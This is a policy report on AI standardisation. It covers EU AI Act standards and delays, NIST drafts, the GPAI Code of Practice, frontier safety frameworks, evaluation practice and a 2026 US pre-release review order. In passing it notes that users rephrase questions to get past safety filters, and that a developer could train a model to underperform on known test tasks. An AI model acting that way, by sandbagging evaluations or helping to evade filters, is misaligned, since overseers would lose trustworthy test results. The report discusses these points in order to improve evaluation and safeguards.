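The comment period on a committee draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. That was 27 months after TR 5469 came out and 23 months after the split. The extra time gives the committee a chance to hear from companies that have tried the Technical Report's ideas. It won't be clear whether the committee did so until the requirements are final and people have used them.

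### Road vehicles get another provisional document

In December 2024, before TS 22440 was ready, ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) for the car industry. It covers the whole life of an AI system in a vehicle, including the quality of the training data, design measures that limit the damage when the AI fails, and the evidence a company needs to argue that the system is safe. According to the proposal for TS 22440, ISO/PAS 8800 had already drawn on TR 5469. TS 22440, the general specification, shares that source, so neither is independent confirmation that the other's approach works.

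In February 2026, ISO listed proposals for two new documents, ISO/PAS 8800-1 on definitions and concepts and ISO/PAS 8800-2 on general requirements (ISO, 2026). Both were at the first stage of the procedure, before any vote. ISO had turned its earlier driving specification, ISO/PAS 21448, into a full standard, but with AI the committee seems to prefer to reorganize the material and keep it in provisional specifications.

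That is probably wise, and separate parts fit the modular approach Gaynor and Bradner recommended. But the titles alone don't show whether the committee has learned from the first text's use. It may have heard from carmakers that the text was hard to apply, or it may simply have too much new material for one document. The six-year limit doesn't force a decision on the first ISO/PAS 8800 until December 2030, so ISO has time to collect evidence from vehicles on the road.

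### NIST's zero drafts

NIST is trying to shorten the early drafting of standards with "zero drafts", which it writes with public input and then hands to a standards body. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* describes the procedure:

1. NIST chooses a topic and narrows it down.
2. It publishes a concept note or an outline.
3. It collects comments in writing and at listening sessions, then writes and publishes a draft.
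4. It submits the text to a standards body through the usual channels, at an advanced stage.

The aim is to produce standards sooner and with input from more people. Someone who could never attend three years of committee meetings might still read an outline and send two pages of comments. The standards body keeps control because its members can change or reject the text. But a well-prepared draft, like an early product, could have a head start over rival approaches if members find it easier to amend than to replace.

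NIST proposed four topics for its zero drafts pilot and took up two: documentation of datasets and models, and methods for testing AI systems. It did not take up the risks of synthetic content or basic concepts and terms. In March 2026, about a year after announcing the pilot, NIST was still turning its outlines into full text and had not yet shown that the method saves time. A zero draft is a text for committees to develop, so any corrections will come from comments unless somebody tries it out first.

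NIST also sorted AI topics by how ready they were for standards. It listed terminology, testing methods and security among the urgent and ready topics. It thought that test datasets and conformity assessment needed more scientific work first, and that explaining how AI systems reach their outputs needed foundational research. On this view, China set pass rates before the field knew how to build a good test dataset. TC260 avoided part of the problem by letting providers write their own questions, but this means nobody can compare the providers' scores.

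NIST has also drafted guidance under its own name, without a vote by a standards committee. The first document covers managing the misuse of powerful AI models, such as to build a biological weapon or attack a computer network. NIST published a draft in July 2024 and a substantially revised one in January 2025, based on readers' comments. The revision gave more detail on how to evaluate models and added material on biological, chemical and cyber risks, openly released models, and companies other than the developer. The guidance was still a draft at the end of 2025.

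The second document, a January 2026 draft on automated benchmark evaluations of language models, covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. Unlike the Chinese standard, it does not set a minimum score. A draft of this kind is fairly easy to test, because two laboratories could follow it with the same model and compare their results. If the results differed, NIST would learn which instructions were unclear. NIST accepted comments on the draft until the end of March.

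A draft can remain in use even if it is left unfinished. ETSI's December 2025 standard still lists the August 2022 second draft of NIST's general framework for managing AI risks, alongside the final version that replaced it in January 2023.

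## What did the European Union do when its AI law came due before the standards?

The European Union's AI Act, a broad law on AI that entered into force on 1 August 2024, set deadlines for compliance, unlike NIST's drafts. From 2 August 2026, providers of "high-risk" AI systems would have to meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The high-risk category includes AI used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Providers of AI that performs a safety function in regulated products, such as machines, had until August 2027.

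The Act sets these requirements only in broad terms. For instance, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. CEN and CENELEC were supposed to supply the detail in harmonised standards, and a company that followed them would get the presumption of conformity. Without the standards, a company can still comply, but it has to work out what the Act requires and be ready to defend its interpretation.

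### How the standards fell behind

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and wanted them by April 2025. The committee therefore had to start work from a draft law that could still change.

JTC 21 told national governments in a presentation that the standards were late because they were technically complex and the first of their kind, and because participants from more than 20 countries had to agree on them (Council of the EU, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025). It also said that many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard.

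In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards for the European Commission. They criticised the requirements' level of detail, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered. In April, Kroet (2025) reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* that the work would probably finish in 2026.

The Commission then issued a new request with a deadline of August 2026, the month the first high-risk duties were due to apply. Even if every standard had arrived on time, the Commission would have had no time to review them, nor companies to apply them. By September 2025, JTC 21 expected to deliver only the first standards in the second half of 2026.

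The standard that is furthest along, on quality management, was late mainly because it started late. It tells a provider how to organise its design, testing, documentation and monitoring. An international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed, but the Commission ruled it out because that standard used "risk" in a different sense and its management system had a different purpose. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the European project won approval in October 2024, 17 months after the Commission's request and only six months before the original deadline. CEN and CENELEC adopted the finished text 21 months later, compared with an average of 3.1 years for harmonised standards that began in Europe. This comparison slightly overstates JTC 21's speed, since its members had presumably discussed the subject before they approved the project.

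### Publish first, answer comments later

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two main changes:

- A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see the drafts for final comments, and the public enquiry would follow as usual.
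- If a draft passed its enquiry vote, it could skip the Formal Vote and go straight to publication. JTC 21 would deal with the enquiry comments in the next version, which it would start preparing immediately.

The second change would make the first edition of a full standard work like a provisional specification, but with more force, because national bodies have to adopt a European Standard and it could also carry the presumption of conformity. Suppose a national body votes for a draft but points out that its test for bias misses a common kind of discrimination. Normally, the committee could fix the test before publication. Under the exceptional rule, companies could use the faulty test until a second edition was ready, and if the Commission cited the first edition, they would be presumed to comply with the law. The Commission could refuse to cite it, but then publishing early would have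 achieved little.

CEN and CENELEC stressed that the measure was temporary and that the enquiry remained open to everyone. Several key people involved in the work opposed handing the drafts to selected experts, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025).

The quality management standard, EN 18286, seems not to have needed the shortcut. The compliance company Lumenova AI (2025), in a post it later updated, says the enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 and a revised text then went through formal approval. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October. That three-month gap is shorter than the 1.2 years that submission and citation take on average. It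 probably helped that the Commission reviewed the standard with its own staff instead of outside consultants, and that some of those staff had attended the committee's meetings.

The table shows the latest recorded stage of the main documents. Most entries come from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July 2026 list by Luxembourg's standards office. The logging entry comes from Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), and the cybersecurity entry comes from iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026).

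| Document | Subject | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in the Official Journal, October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Reached enquiry, spring 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Slovenian edition of the draft, July 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 and 18229-3 | Transparency and human oversight | In development, July 2026 |
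| prEN 18281 | Accuracy of computer vision | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development, July 2026 |

("prEN" marks a draft European Standard.) CEN and CENELEC had aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

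The new standard EN 18286 mainly supports one article of the Act, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says the standard "changes everything". The standard covers procedures, which have also been the easiest part to write in other young fields. A company could follow it fully and still have no agreed way of showing that its system is accurate enough or free of unacceptable bias.

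### The 2026 amendment

Parliament and the Council postponed the high-risk duties with very little time to spare. The amendment, European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of those duties would have applied. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, gives the new dates:

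| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

According to the amendment's second recital, delays in the standards, the national authorities and the arrangements for assessing conformity had produced "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". Providers of most stand-alone systems could still comply without a harmonised standard, because the Act lets them assess their own systems, and the legislators did not say that compliance was impossible. The main exception is biometric identification, where a provider without a standard to follow needs an outside assessor. Since the national arrangements were also late, finished standards might not have been enough to keep the original date.

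In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the high-risk duties should start some months after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Parliament and the Council made those dates fixed instead. Companies can plan for a fixed date, but it may again arrive before the standards are ready.

Under another recital, the Commission should request further standards for products covered by both the AI Act and older product laws, and base them on the AI standards it has already cited. This may make early mistakes harder to correct, because if committees copy a weak clause from EN 18286 into the new standards, they will have to fix it in several places.

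### A code for general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose AI models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the amendment did not defer them. These models can perform many kinds of task, and other companies build them into their products. No harmonised standards existed for them either, but the Act provided for a stopgap, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

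Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the Code, with comments from more than a thousand participants. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline and three weeks before the duties began. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models. The chapter on safety and security applies only to models with "systemic risk", a category the Act presumes to include any model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Developers who sign this chapter commit to, among other things, writing a safety framework, assessing risks such as help with biological weapons, and reporting serious incidents.

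Signing the Code is voluntary. On 1 August 2025 the Commission and a board of national representatives judged the Code adequate, so a signatory may rely on it to show that it meets the Act's duties. A developer that doesn't sign has to show this another way. Since August 2026 the Commission has also had the power to fine developers, and it can take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

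A developer that has followed the Code can offer that as evidence that it complies with the Act, and the Commission has said it will focus on checking whether signatories keep to the Code. But following the Code does not create a presumption of conformity, which would put the burden of proof on the Commission.

About two dozen companies had signed the Code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. None of the large Chinese developers was on the first list of signatories.

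The Act requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to encourage and facilitate revisions of the Code, particularly as standards emerge, but sets no interval for them. The AI Office should have good evidence for revisions, because signatories of the safety chapter send it reports on their models. If it uses those reports to change a clause and says so, the Code will meet the test for learning.

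Correcting a single clause of the Code may be awkward, however. Someone complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, that parts of the Code did not match the Act, including its rules on reporting energy consumption. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*, the Commission said it could judge the Code only as a whole and could not amend particular provisions. The Ombudsman closed the inquiry in October 2026 and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

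Harmonised standards are eventually meant to replace the Code, but the Commission's 2025 request to CEN and CENELEC covers only high-risk systems, so none of the drafts JTC 21 is writing for that request will replace it. The handover could also leave a gap because the Act, read literally, lets developers rely on the Code until a harmonised standard is "published", but the presumption of conformity begins only when the Commission cites the standard. For EN 18286, adoption and citation were three months apart.

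### Was the delay a good idea?

The best argument for postponement is that companies can now use a standard before the law gives them a strong reason to. EN 18286 was available with full legal effect more than 13 months before the first high-risk duties apply. This interval could serve as a trial period if companies report which clauses fail and JTC 21 keeps a record, though nobody designed it as one. Postponement may also have spared companies from building compliance systems around their own guesses and then paying to replace them.

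The delay harms the people the Act is meant to protect. A job applicant rejected by a biased hiring system in early 2027 will lack safeguards that the original timetable would have provided. Raposo, by contrast, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and complains that the EU only gave itself more time and made changes that are "more cosmetic than real".

Critics can also say that the EU rewarded delay. Some of the experts who write the Act's standards work for companies that will have to obey it, and those companies benefit if late standards postpone the law. This is a flaw in the incentives, but it doesn't show that anyone stalled on purpose. The late start and inexperienced drafters explain much of the delay. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) expected the proposed changes to have little effect on JTC 21's work,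 and EN 18286 arrived before the committee's second deadline.

Fixed dates are better in this respect than the Commission's original plan, which could have postponed the duties by another month for each month of delay. But the legislators have moved the dates once, and companies may reasonably expect them to do it again if the risk management standard is still unfinished in late 2027. The legislators could instead have used the Act's approach to general-purpose models, whose developers' duties began on time, with the Code as interim guidance, while the Commission could not impose fines for the first year. This would be harder to do for high-risk systems, which have far more providers and many national regulators, but it would have kept pressure on both the companies and the committee.

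### Did haste make the process less open?

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about how JTC 21 worked. The public could not see the committee's agendas or minutes, or find out who employed its experts, although the standards would have legal effect. The group also argued that large technology companies dominated the work.

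The Commission's reply of February 2026 was only partly reassuring. It said a questionnaire within JTC 21 had found that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. But an independent expert may be a consultant with corporate clients, and outsiders can't check whether this is so, because even the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each person. The Commission also argued that a harmonised standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, and that releasing preparatory papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

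In April the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, replied that the EU's Court of Justice had recognised a public interest in access to finished harmonised standards, but had not decided whether that interest extended to agendas, minutes and lists of participants (European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). Her decision of 25 November 2026 found no maladministration, according to the summary in European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but encouraged it to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent. She publicised this request two days later in European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*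 (2026).

Her request is good evidence that the process was too closed, but only weak evidence that haste was the cause. Corporate Europe Observatory complained three months before CEN and CENELEC adopted the exceptional measures, and JTC 21's minutes were just as confidential when the work was going slowly. If haste made the process less open, it would be through the small drafting group and the postponed comments, which should affect the six delayed drafts more than EN 18286. If JTC 21 publishes any of those drafts without a Formal Vote, it could release the unanswered enquiry comments with them, so that users would at least know which clauses reviewers had questioned.

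## Which parts of frontier AI risk management are ready for a specification?

JTC 21's standards cover particular uses of AI, such as hiring. Companies that build frontier AI mostly manage the dangers of the models themselves under their own safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI each published one in late 2023, the earliest to appear, according to *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI developers. A framework typically names a few severe risks, such as help with making biological weapons, and sets a capability threshold for each, which is how capable a model would have to be for the risk to become serious. The developer tests its models against the thresholds and promises stronger safeguards for any model that reaches one.

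Standards bodies have begun drafting documents on this subject, though some researchers think other organisations should write the most technical parts.

### The argument for staying behind the frontier

Roberts and Ziosi argue in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that bodies such as ISO and IEC should keep to "trailing-edge" problems, which people already understand fairly well. Industry consortia and government AI safety institutes would write the detailed requirements for "leading-edge" problems, such as how to test the newest models. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, including people who write standards, people at competing organisations, and users in companies and government. They included users because the people who write standards have an interest in producing more of them.

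Fairness in language models was the test case. With an ordinary hiring algorithm, a tester can count how many men and women get interviews. A common American rule of thumb treats a success rate below 80% of the most successful group's as a warning sign. If a company interviews 50% of the men who apply and 42% of the women, the ratio is 84%, which is above the threshold. One interviewee said that a standard following this rule would be illegal to use in Britain. A language model is even harder to test, because it writes text for many purposes and there may be no interviews or loans to count.

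The interviewees also complained that even a PAS is slow compared with AI development, and that its lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to control the text. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts "struggle to put five hours a week in". Some frontier developers, including OpenAI, were largely absent. Efforts to include more people had slowed the work because newcomers reopened nearly settled questions.

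The study is good evidence about how standards bodies work, but weaker evidence about which parts of frontier AI are ready for a specification. Fairness is an especially hard case because people disagree about values as well as facts. Two laboratories that get different results from the same hacking test have a more ordinary problem, which clearer instructions might fix. Roberts and Ziosi acknowledge that their case isn't representative. They want standards bodies to write about procedures, and object mainly to detailed technical requirements, including those that ISO and IEC might publish as a TS.

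### The projects already under way

INCITS, an American committee that develops information technology standards, has started a broader project than Roberts and Ziosi's division might suggest. Its *Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI*, project 594202x, is meant to cover every stage of risk management for the most advanced general-purpose systems. In *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), ANSI, which accredits American standards developers, invited companies, officials, academics and civil society to take part on 16 June, but gave no date for a draft.

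The Frontier Model Forum supports the project, and its director, Chris Meserole, said the standard would ensure that risk management "keeps pace with the technology itself". This support partly answers the complaint that frontier developers stay away from standards work. It also means the companies whose practices the standard would govern may have the most influence over it, since they know those practices best.

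Singapore wants ISO and IEC to write standards faster. At a meeting of SC 42 in April 2026, one Singaporean official said that standards "can no longer follow mature markets" (Galvez, 2026, *Singapore pushes faster global AI-standards framework*). Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, and red teaming means having people or software attack a system to find its weaknesses. Singapore also runs the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in which companies try out testing methods on real systems. These trials could give the drafters evidence from use before anyone votes on a text.

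The project is narrower than the political case for it. ISO/IEC's *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI* limits it to systems that take text and return text, which may leave out a model that operates a computer. The project will build on another specification, ISO/IEC's *Red teaming* (2025), which was registered as a project only a year before Singapore's announcement. SC 42 has finished two broader documents, ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* and ISO/IEC's *Overview of differentiated benchmarking of AI system quality characteristics* (2026).

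Government AI safety institutes could supply some of the expertise that standards committees lack. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposes three groups of countries for this:

- Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, who are broadly aligned politically, could work quickly on subjects such as safety thresholds, but other countries might not accept the result.
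- A group including the United States and China could agree on matters that build trust, such as plans for responding to incidents.
- A group as broad as SC 42's membership would have the most legitimacy, but the least speed and expertise. The paper suggests it could develop shared methods for interpretability, which means working out how a model reaches its outputs.

The last suggestion is odd because it would give interpretability, one of the least mature subjects, to the slowest group. The paper itself cites NIST's view that interpretability needs more foundational research. The general idea is still sound, because institutes that test models can find out which instructions work. In 2025 Roberts and Ziosi thought the institutes' links with standards bodies looked weak, whereas MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, already had a formal liaison with ISO and IEC's AI committees.

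| Project | Type of document | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| INCITS 594202x, frontier AI risks | US standard | Inviting participants, June 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8, generative text systems | TS | Approved project, with a working group's draft, June 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42119-7, red teaming | TS | Registered as a project, April 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42119-2, overview of AI testing | TS | Published, 2025 |
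| ISO/IEC 42106, benchmarking | TR | Published, July 2026 |
| Drafting by AI safety institutes | Not decided | Proposal, 2024 |

### How company frameworks compare with existing standards

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with risk management standards. These included ISO 31000, which applies to any organisation, ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts ISO 31000 to AI, and ISO 14971, which covers medical devices. The table summarises the comparison.

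| Subject | Company frameworks | Risk management standards |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | A named officer or group, usually with approval from senior managers | Top management, with a separate body to oversee it |
| Finding risks | Mostly a fixed list of severe risks | A search for all reasonably foreseeable risks |
| Analysing risks | Mainly tests of the model, sometimes with a trigger for deeper testing | Several methods, leading to an estimate of likelihood and severity |
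| Acceptable risk | Descriptions of dangerous capabilities | Criteria based on likelihood and severity |
| Safeguards | Measures specific to AI, such as misuse filters and staged release | General steps, including a check on the risk that remains |
| Serious incidents | Reporting procedures in some frameworks | Not explicitly covered in the general standards |

The standards and the companies' frameworks overlap most on organisation. Under both, somebody has to be responsible, senior people have to see the results, and the company has to update its approach. The standards are better for examining why a company chose a particular limit, while the frameworks contain more measures that suit frontier AI. Standards bodies and companies could therefore learn from each other.

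Ziosi and colleagues chose these five frameworks because they were among the oldest and most established, so newer ones may differ more. They also worked from published documents, and a company may have careful but unpublished reasons for its thresholds. In that case, the comparison shows a gap in disclosure more than in practice.

### Vocabulary

Vocabulary is nearly ready, although companies and standards bodies still use some of the same words differently. In an ISO standard, "risk evaluation" means deciding whether a risk is acceptable. AI developers use "evaluation" for a test of the model, which provides evidence for that decision. Even ISO standards define "risk" differently, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives in ISO 31000 and as a combination of the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971.

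OpenAI considers "marginal risk", the extra risk that a model creates compared with some baseline, and Microsoft's framework also refers to it. The choice of baseline can change the result. Suppose a novice has a 2% chance of making a dangerous toxin with a search engine and a 3% chance with a new model. The model adds one percentage point compared with the search engine, but nothing compared with a rival's already released model that also raises the chance to 3%. A specification could require developers to name their baseline without prescribing one.

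A TS would suit these terms. ISO and IEC are already updating their general AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, for newer systems, and BSI's experience with nanoparticles suggests that definitions are fairly easy to revise. The main danger is that a law might rely on a definition. If a law applies only to models with a "severe" capability, redefining that word would change which companies have to comply.

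### Incident reports and documentation

Some companies already have procedures for reporting serious incidents, and signatories of the EU's Code of Practice commit to reporting them. NIST considers plans for incident response and recovery ready for standardisation. What counts as an incident is less settled. If a model gives someone dangerous instructions and the person uses them, that is clearly an incident, but companies may disagree about whether it is one if a filter stops the answer at the last moment.

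A TS could set a common form for incident reports before all the categories are agreed. The form could have fields for the version of the model involved, the tools the model could use, the safeguards that failed and how the company found out. The categories could go in a registry with provisional and permanent entries, as the IETF recommends for experimental names. Regulators could decide separately which incidents companies must report and how soon.

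Incident reporting should start early because it can improve the other parts of risk management. If ten reports describe the same failure of a safeguard, a committee has a reason to change its advice on that safeguard. But companies may hold back embarrassing details if the reports become public or lead to fines. Ziosi and colleagues recommend protected reporting channels and clear rules on what a company may redact.

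Documentation is at a similar stage. Meta's framework provides for model cards, which summarise what a model can do and how the company tested it, and OpenAI promises to disclose some test results and safeguards when a model passes a high-risk threshold. Both companies still largely decide for themselves how much to disclose.

The research organisation METR has found enough common ground to write a template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the EU's Code and leaves blanks for a developer to fill in. Outsiders can also compare companies' written frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses 12 of them against 65 criteria, and notes that new laws increasingly build the frameworks into their reporting requirements. However, a company could score well by promising more than it does.

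A PAS would probably suit documentation best, because a committee could adopt an outside text such as METR's template, which is in the public domain. The committee should require facts, such as how many people tested the model and for how long, and make companies mark what they left out. It should not require a score on a particular benchmark, since companies might keep reporting it after the benchmark stopped being informative.

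### The risk management process

The basic process of risk management is well established in other industries. A company identifies risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable, reduces the ones that aren't, and checks the result. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) adapts this process to frontier AI using practices from aviation and nuclear power. It recommends doing much of the work before the final training run, to reduce the burden later.

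Parts of the process are still hard to apply to frontier AI. Under the usual standards, a company starts by defining what its product is for. That is easy for an insulin pump, but a general-purpose model might write poetry for one customer and control laboratory equipment for another. Ziosi and colleagues suggest using customer contracts and monitoring after release to find out how people use a model. They also point out that a company's own use of a model could create severe risks, although the company then knows the setting in which the model is used.

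Companies also have more to learn about finding new risks. Most frameworks start from a fixed list of risks, even though the Frontier Model Forum says developers must prepare for capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged. Meta is a partial exception because it holds workshops with outside experts and works through scenarios to look for new dangers. Little public evidence shows whether such methods find risks that a fixed list would miss.

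INCITS could therefore write requirements for the process now, but would be wise to publish the first version for trial use. That version could require a company to search for new risks every few months and record what it finds, without prescribing a method. Internationally, a Technical Specification (TS) would serve the same purpose. The parts of risk management that cover who is responsible and who checks their work are mature enough for a full standard, though it would have to allow for differences between a company that mainly sells AI and one like Google, where AI is part of a much larger business.

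### Evaluation methods

Companies agree that they should test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, but the tests change and are difficult to compare. Suppose a model completes a hacking task in 5% of attempts. A laboratory that gives the model one attempt will probably report a failure. If another laboratory gives it 50 independent attempts and counts any success as a pass, the model has about a 92% chance of passing. Both results could be correct, but a reader who saw only the results might think the laboratories had tested different models.

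The tools a model has can also affect its test results. Google's framework provides for testing models with additional software that helps them carry out tasks, because people are likely to use the models that way. Testing a model without such software could make it look safer than it will be in practice.

A TS could usefully require laboratories to report the number of attempts, the tools, the model's version and whether its safeguards were on. As with NIST's draft on benchmarks, two laboratories could try out the text by comparing their results. Anthropic and Microsoft run a short test first, then a deeper one if the short test finds warning signs. This saves effort, but a specification would have to address the risk that the short test misses something. A laboratory could check for this by occasionally running the deeper test on models that passed the short one.

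Roberts and Ziosi have the better case on the choice of individual benchmarks. A consortium or safety institute can replace a benchmark without a ballot of national bodies, while a standard on how to report results stays the same. If a committee wants to discuss particular benchmarks, it can do so in a Technical Report, or let competing Technical Specifications describe different methods. Certification should wait, although Singapore's officials emphasise its importance for adoption. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees warned that a model's certificate could lose its value soon after being issued, because developers keep changing their models.

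### Capability thresholds and the US review framework

Most companies describe their thresholds in words, usually as a scenario they want to prevent. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies xAI and the start-up Magic as exceptions that rely heavily on benchmark scores. Some companies have one threshold for each risk, while others have several levels. It is unclear, even within one company, whether a high level for biological weapons represents as much danger as a high level for computer attacks.

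In aviation, the limit for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours, which would take one aircraft about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Engineers can estimate such small probabilities by testing parts and studying long accident records. Nobody has a comparable record for AI and biological weapons, so a numerical limit on the probability of an attack would be mostly guesswork at present. Anthropic modelled its levels loosely on the American rules for handling dangerous biological materials, but that does not show that the levels are in the right place.

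Thresholds are therefore a poor subject for a TS that sets common limits. A TR could collect existing thresholds and explain the reasons for them. If governments need a threshold sooner, interim guidance would fit better, and the United States has already used it for cyber capabilities.

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary system for reviewing models before release. The official text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out the main elements:

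1. Agencies develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides after consulting other officials.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
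4. The developer and the government choose trusted partners to receive the model early, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

The order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected draft from May allowed 90 days of access, and some industry officials wanted 14 days. The final figure therefore looks more like a compromise than an estimate of how long the tests take.

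An official said in early August that the White House's framework for testing AI models was ready (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026), but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). By then federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the framework (Hale, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, 2026). A coalition from the left and right also wanted it published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

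The system is voluntary and issues no certificates, so the government could change it fairly easily, which suits interim guidance. Agencies will also see results from real models, which could help them correct the threshold. But outsiders can't tell whether any correction follows from the evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, and nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners.

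Keeping the tests secret makes sense because a developer could train a model to do badly on tasks it had seen, and the tasks might help attackers. Those reasons don't apply to the criteria for trusted partners or the procedure for disputing a decision, which the government could publish separately. It could also give the threshold an expiry date and explain any changes to it in general terms.

### Adequacy of safeguards

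The hardest thing to specify is how a company should decide that its safeguards are good enough. In their frameworks, companies list many measures but rarely explain how they will show that these work. OpenAI is unusual in describing how it will choose safeguards and judge whether they are sufficient. Microsoft compares the risk before and after applying safeguards, and considers whether a model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

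A developer might show that a filter blocks 99% of a fixed set of harmful questions. But someone determined to get an answer will rephrase the question until it gets through, and the fixed set may contain no such rephrasings. ETSI's AI security standard does not solve this problem either.

Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, on safety in standards, designers should first make a product inherently safe, then add protective devices, and only then rely on information for users. For a language model, this might mean first leaving dangerous material out of the training data, then adding a filter, and only then relying on a usage policy. But this order may not hold for a model that can look up the missing material online.

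A committee could put worked examples in a technical report for now. It would have to ask companies for their test results, since a technical report can't require them. A process specification could separately require each developer to write down why it thinks its safeguards are sufficient, which attacks it tried, and which came closest to succeeding. The specification shouldn't set a pass mark until different teams can test the same safeguards and reach similar conclusions.

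## How quickly would a frontier AI specification go out of date?

Even when a subject is ready for a specification, it may change before the document is published. No standards body's specification on frontier AI risk is old enough to show how quickly one goes out of date. The closest substitute is the developers' own safety frameworks, because the companies date each version and usually explain what they changed.

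### How often companies rewrite their own rules

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions in its changelog, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* lists four. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced an initial beta version (OpenAI, 2023).

| Developer | First version | Latest version counted | Revisions | Average interval | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | July 2026 | 8 | 4.2 months | 27 days to 13 months |
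| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | April 2026 | 3 | 7.7 months | 7 to 9 months |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | April 2025 | 1 | 16 months | – |

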